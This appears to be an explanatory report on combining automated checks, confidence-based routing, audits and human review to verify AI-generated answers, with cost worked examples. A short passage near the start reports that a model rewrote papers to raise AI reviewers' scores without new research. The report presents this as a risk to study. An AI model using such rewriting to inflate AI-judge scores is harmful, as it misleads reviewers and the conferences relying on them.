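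In early November, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice the earlier number and slightly above the range the committee had expected. The rules may still have kept out many others, and some of those listed may have dropped out when the videos were due two weeks later. Watching every 25-minute video in full would take the committee almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of its 99 members.

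ICLR has set looser limits for 2027, allowing 20 papers per author, or one for authors who have never published at a major conference in the field. A limit on numbers is easy to enforce, but it doesn't depend on quality, so it can block an expert's good twenty-first paper and still allow a newcomer's bad first one.

Conferences could also let AI write the reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, after analysing 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, about 21% of which a detector had labelled as AI-generated. When they paired accepted papers with rejected ones, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. But human scores helped determine which papers were accepted, so this is weak evidence that people are better judges of quality.

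Their second finding is more worrying for a conference that wants to shorten its queue, because any author could raise a paper's AI review score before submitting without doing new research. The researchers gave a model 60 papers with AI reviews of them and had it rewrite the text. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average.

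## Using several checks together

Checks differ so much in price that their order, and which answers get which check, can matter as much as the checks themselves. The simplest arrangement is a sequence, where each answer goes through one check after another and is rejected if it fails any of them. Routing sends only risky or doubtful answers to a person and accepts the rest. In assisted review, a tool gathers evidence and a person decides every case.

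### Checks in sequence

Suppose the transport office has three ways to check a briefing. All the figures here are invented.

| Check | Cost | Chance of rejecting | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link lookup | $0.001 | 8% | $0.01 |
| Support check by a model | $0.02 | 30% | $0.07 |
| Expert | $50 | 20% | $250 |

Sending every briefing straight to the expert costs $50 each. If the lookup and the support check go first, only 0.92 × 0.70, or 64.4%, of briefings reach the expert, and the average cost is

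0.001 + 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.644 × 50 = $32.22

The cheapest order runs checks from lowest to highest cost divided by chance of rejecting. Ünlüyurt (2025) reviews the mathematics behind this rule in *Sequential testing problem*. If two checks have costs *a* and *b* and rejection chances *x* and *y*, running the first check first costs *a* + (1 − *x*)*b* on average, and the other order costs *b* + (1 − *y*)*a*. The first order is therefore cheaper when *a*/*x* is less than *b*/*y*.

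Starting with the cheapest check can cost more overall. Suppose a $1 check rejects 2% of answers, a $5 check rejects half, and rejected answers skip the second check. Running the $5 check first costs an average of $5.50 per answer, compared with $5.90 if the $1 check runs first.

The rule assumes that the checks' results are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a support check would also reject most claims whose source doesn't exist. If it would reject everything the lookup rejects, the two together remove only 30% of briefings, and the average cost is about $35. When results are dependent, finding the best order is NP-complete, according to Ünlüyurt, so there is no known quick method for large numbers of checks. An office with three checks can try all six orders on old briefings.

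Choosing the order of the checks also requires finding out how often each one rejects an answer. *Larch* (2026), a paper on database searches that use language models as filters, describes one system that tries its filters on 5% of the records before choosing an order, and another that collects the rejection rates as it runs.

The $32 is the price per draft, not per usable briefing. If the filters reject exactly the drafts the expert would reject, a usable briefing costs about $78 without the filters and $50 with them. A filter that rejects good drafts saves less, because the office has to pay to replace those drafts.

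Filters that can only reject answers save little money when most answers are good. If a better model lowers the rejection rates to 1% and 3%, the expert still sees 96% of the briefings, and the average cost rises to $48.

A filter that can also accept briefings saves much more. Suppose it accepts the 60% that look safest and sends the rest to the expert. The average cost falls to about $20 per briefing, but if 2% of the accepted briefings are wrong, 12 errors get through per thousand briefings. If the expert would have caught them all, the office saves about $2,500 per extra error, which is worthwhile for typing mistakes in internal notes but probably not for a public consultation.

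*CascadeFilter* (2026) describes a design of this kind for sorting documents. A cheap model decides the clear cases and forwards the uncertain ones to a more expensive model. Accuracy can fall if the system accepts all of the cheap model's verdicts or gives it an extract too short to include the evidence.

Checks in a sequence are most useful when they test for different things. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) followed 38 test runs of a company's marketing chatbot. A new version went ahead only if it met all five targets for task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and citing evidence. Versions that failed narrowly went to engineers, and those that failed severely were rejected. Two versions failed severely, and both would have gone ahead without the evidence target. On a sample of 60 cases, a model judge agreed with the automatic checks little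 more often than chance. The low agreement wasn't necessarily a fault, because the two methods could detect different problems. The judge was given only the text of the replies, so it couldn't detect slow responses, but it found poor content that the automatic checks missed.

### Which answers to send to a person

Routing depends on a signal that separates likely errors from safe answers. The obvious one is the model's own stated confidence.

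Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested several signals on a small open-weight model answering mostly questions about short passages. The model's stated confidence was close to useless. It took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, and nearly all of them passed a cut-off of 0.5. It looked well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence roughly matched the share of answers that were right. But a model that is right 81% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 81% for every answer, and a router can't use that to choose which answers to check.

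In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model's average estimate of its chance of resolving a conjecture was 62%, but it resolved 10% of them. Its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures it did resolve, so they could still help someone decide which ones to look at first.

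A second model can also provide a signal of whether an answer is correct. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used one small model to measure how improbable the words in another's answer were. This takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

The table shows how often each signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin flip would score 50%. The tasks differ, so only rows from the same source are comparable.

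| Signal | Right answer ranked higher | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, passage questions | Close to 50% | Alves and Vermeersch |
| Probability the model gave its own words, passage questions | 80% | Alves and Vermeersch |
| Score trained on the model's internal state, passage questions | 88% | Alves and Vermeersch |
| Stated confidence, open conjectures | 71% | Khaitan and colleagues |
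| Model's own uncertainty, general knowledge | 59% | Gorbett and Jana |
| Second model's surprise, general knowledge | 73% | Gorbett and Jana |

The trained score did best. With a cut-off of 0.5, 76% of the right answers passed, and 95% of the answers that passed were right, up from 81% before. But the score requires graded examples and access to the model's internals, and it transferred only modestly to new kinds of question.

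Stated confidence varies a lot between models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 finance questions to answer from a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers, but only 83% were right. Sending answers below 90% to a person would have caught none of the errors. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was more useful. With irrelevant documents mixed in, it gave a confidence figure for 118 answers, and sending the 37 below 90% to a person would have caught 14 of the 23 errors.

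Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or more. The figure drops to about 50% under a provisional rescoring that accepts more ways of writing a correct answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models aren't always better calibrated, so an office that changes models should test the confidence scores again.

Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), older OpenAI models answered each expert-level science question 50 times. For 77% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

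Novelty may be a better signal where people have already judged many similar cases. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini decide when a change in a cancer patient's drugs counted as a new line of treatment. Changes involving transplants made up 9% of the decisions and 34% of the errors. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the decisions but 5% of the errors.

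The method estimates the chance of error from clinicians' past verdicts on similar changes. If clinicians have given ten similar changes the same verdict, and the model's calls matched every time, the estimated chance of error is about 2%. With one such precedent, it is 27%. Clinicians review the patients with the least support first, and each verdict improves the next round of estimates.

| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed before only 5% of all patients had an uncorrected error |
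|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Least support from past verdicts | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

This was a simulation with 136 patients, and it treated the clinicians' verdicts as correct. Even the best practical signal sent nearly half the patients to a person.

The stakes don't predict errors, but they determine how sure the office has to be before it skips a review. A review is worth its cost when

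chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × harm from the error > cost of the review

If a review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors, it is worth doing for a claim that could cause $5,000 of damage when the chance that the claim is wrong is above 1.25%. For a claim that could do $100 of damage, the threshold is 62.5%.

### Auditing the answers nobody reviewed

A router's worst mistakes are confident errors, which nobody reviews because the router sends only doubtful answers for review. Reviewers therefore can't tell from the answers they see how many confident errors there are. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro had the same gap, because nobody examined the tasks that its filter had passed.

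The remedy is to have someone check a random sample of the accepted answers, preferably without knowing that the router accepted them. The sample has to be large enough to catch infrequent errors. If an office accepts 700 briefings a month and 3% are wrong, 21 wrong briefings go into circulation. An audit of 35 briefings would find about one of them on average, and none in a third of months. The office should pool several months of audits before concluding that the router is safe, and start again when it changes the model.

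More graded examples can also reduce review. Simulations for *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) required statistical confidence that routing would lower accuracy by at most two points. Raising the number of graded examples from 96 to 384 cut the typical share of cases the system escalated from 32% to 13%, because it needed a smaller safety margin.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds two sensible rules. Developers should choose the cut-off on one set of examples, test it on another, and not loosen it after seeing the test errors. They should also measure reviewers' accuracy, including how often reviewers approve the machine's errors and how often they change answers that were right.

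To evaluate AI search tools, the scientific publisher Elsevier has two models rate each response from 1 to 5. A person decides when the models disagree or the question is complex, and people spot-check the cases where the models agree. Roche (2025) reports in *LLMs as a Jury* that this process cut the experts' workload by more than 80%. This is the company's own account, and it includes no error rate for the cases where the models agreed.

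### A test on 3,600 scientific statements

*Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) compares running checks in sequence with routing on the same material, the Computer Science Knowledge Graph. This is a database of 41 million short statements, such as "support vector machine outperforms decision tree", that software extracted from research papers. Two automatic checks already removed doubtful statements from it.

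The researchers measured precision, the share of accepted statements that are right, and recall, the share of right statements that get accepted. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Statements people reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checks | 75% | 79% | 77% | 0 |
| GPT-4o added as a final check | 87% | 62% | 72% | 0 |
| People settle disagreements between Claude Sonnet and the existing checks | 78% | 86% | 82% | 444 of 3,600 |

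Adding GPT-4o as a final check raised precision by 12 points but lowered F1 by 5, because an extra check that can only reject statements also rejects more correct ones. Sending disagreements to people raised F1 by 5 points and required them to review about an eighth of the statements.

Much of that improvement probably came from reconsidering rejected statements. About a third of the statements that one of the existing checks had removed were correct, and this arrangement could restore them. When Claude Sonnet settled the disagreements with no people involved, F1 still reached 80%.

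The human share of the gain is also uncertain because the test simulated the person, using a verdict from one of the three experts whose majority vote had set the right answers. In a smaller test with four new reviewers, F1 rose from 75% to 79%, and it also reached 79% when Claude Sonnet decided alone. When the new reviewers checked every statement that had passed the existing checks, F1 fell to 56% because they rejected many that the original experts had approved. The original experts were more senior, but either group could have been wrong.

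### Do people and AI do better together?

Assisted review keeps a person in charge of every decision, so its value depends on how well people use the tool's output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

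People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment shows both patterns with the same design.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

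Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. This matters for checking because the AI is now often better at the task than the person checking it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has held for generative models. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 420 papers that AI agents found and analysed. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

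Recent medical trials suggest the same. In *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier report of Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians with conventional resources averaged 75%, less than either group with AI. The AI alone scored 90%, though chance could explain its lead over the physicians who used it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in the trial on managing patients' care, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Nobody has established why physicians often fail to match the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible reasons, and notes that the best-known trial tested none of them.

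These results don't show that an office should drop its reviewers, because most of the experiments measured average performance at a task, while a reviewer's job is to catch the occasional serious error. The 2026 update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work, as they do on Community Notes when software writes notes and people rate them. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed from the others in other ways.

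One way to divide the work is to have an AI critic look for faults in an answer and a person decide whether they are real. The DeepFact specialists became much more accurate after reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and evidence, which is encouraging, though seeing the claims again may also have helped.

The number of errors found depends heavily on how the reviewer uses the critic. Suppose a reviewer finds half the errors in a briefing and a critic finds 60%, independently. Together they can find 80% if the reviewer reads the whole briefing and then investigates the critic's objections. They can find at most 60% if the reviewer reads only the flagged passages, and fewer if the reviewer wrongly dismisses some objections, which is more likely when the critic raises many false alarms.

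### One briefing through a combined design

The transport office could combine all three arrangements for its briefing on speed limits. Suppose the briefing makes 12 claims.

Ordinary software runs the first checks. It looks up the cited article in a catalogue, runs the script on a small table with a known answer, and compares the script's input with the counts in the article to catch any mistyped numbers. If a check fails, the briefing goes back to the model with a description of the fault.

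A support check then compares each claim with the article. It finds support for the 2019 date and the 23% fall, but nothing about children. The model therefore deletes "mostly among children", and the new sentence goes through the checks from the beginning.

Next, the router accepts nine routine claims and sends three to the road-safety engineer. One of the three is that a lower speed limit would reduce injuries in the town, which the engineer must review however confident the model is, because the council may act on it. The engineer first writes down what else could explain the fall in injuries, then opens the article's passages and the yearly counts, and only then reads a critic's objections. The counts show an unusually bad year before the change, and the article covers only residential streets, so the engineer rewrites the claim.

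If the engineer's part costs $15, the automatic checks 25 cents, and one briefing in 20 gets a full $50 audit, the average cost is about $18 per briefing, compared with $50 for full expert review. But small error rates add up over many claims. If 2% of the claims the router accepts are wrong, and the errors fall at random, about one briefing in six contains at least one wrong claim that no person reviewed. The office could lower that rate by sending more claims to the engineer, or tolerate it if the router accepts only claims that would do little harm if wrong.

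Every step could still miss the change in how the neighbouring city's police record injuries, because neither the article nor the table mentions it. An auditor might find out by phoning the city.
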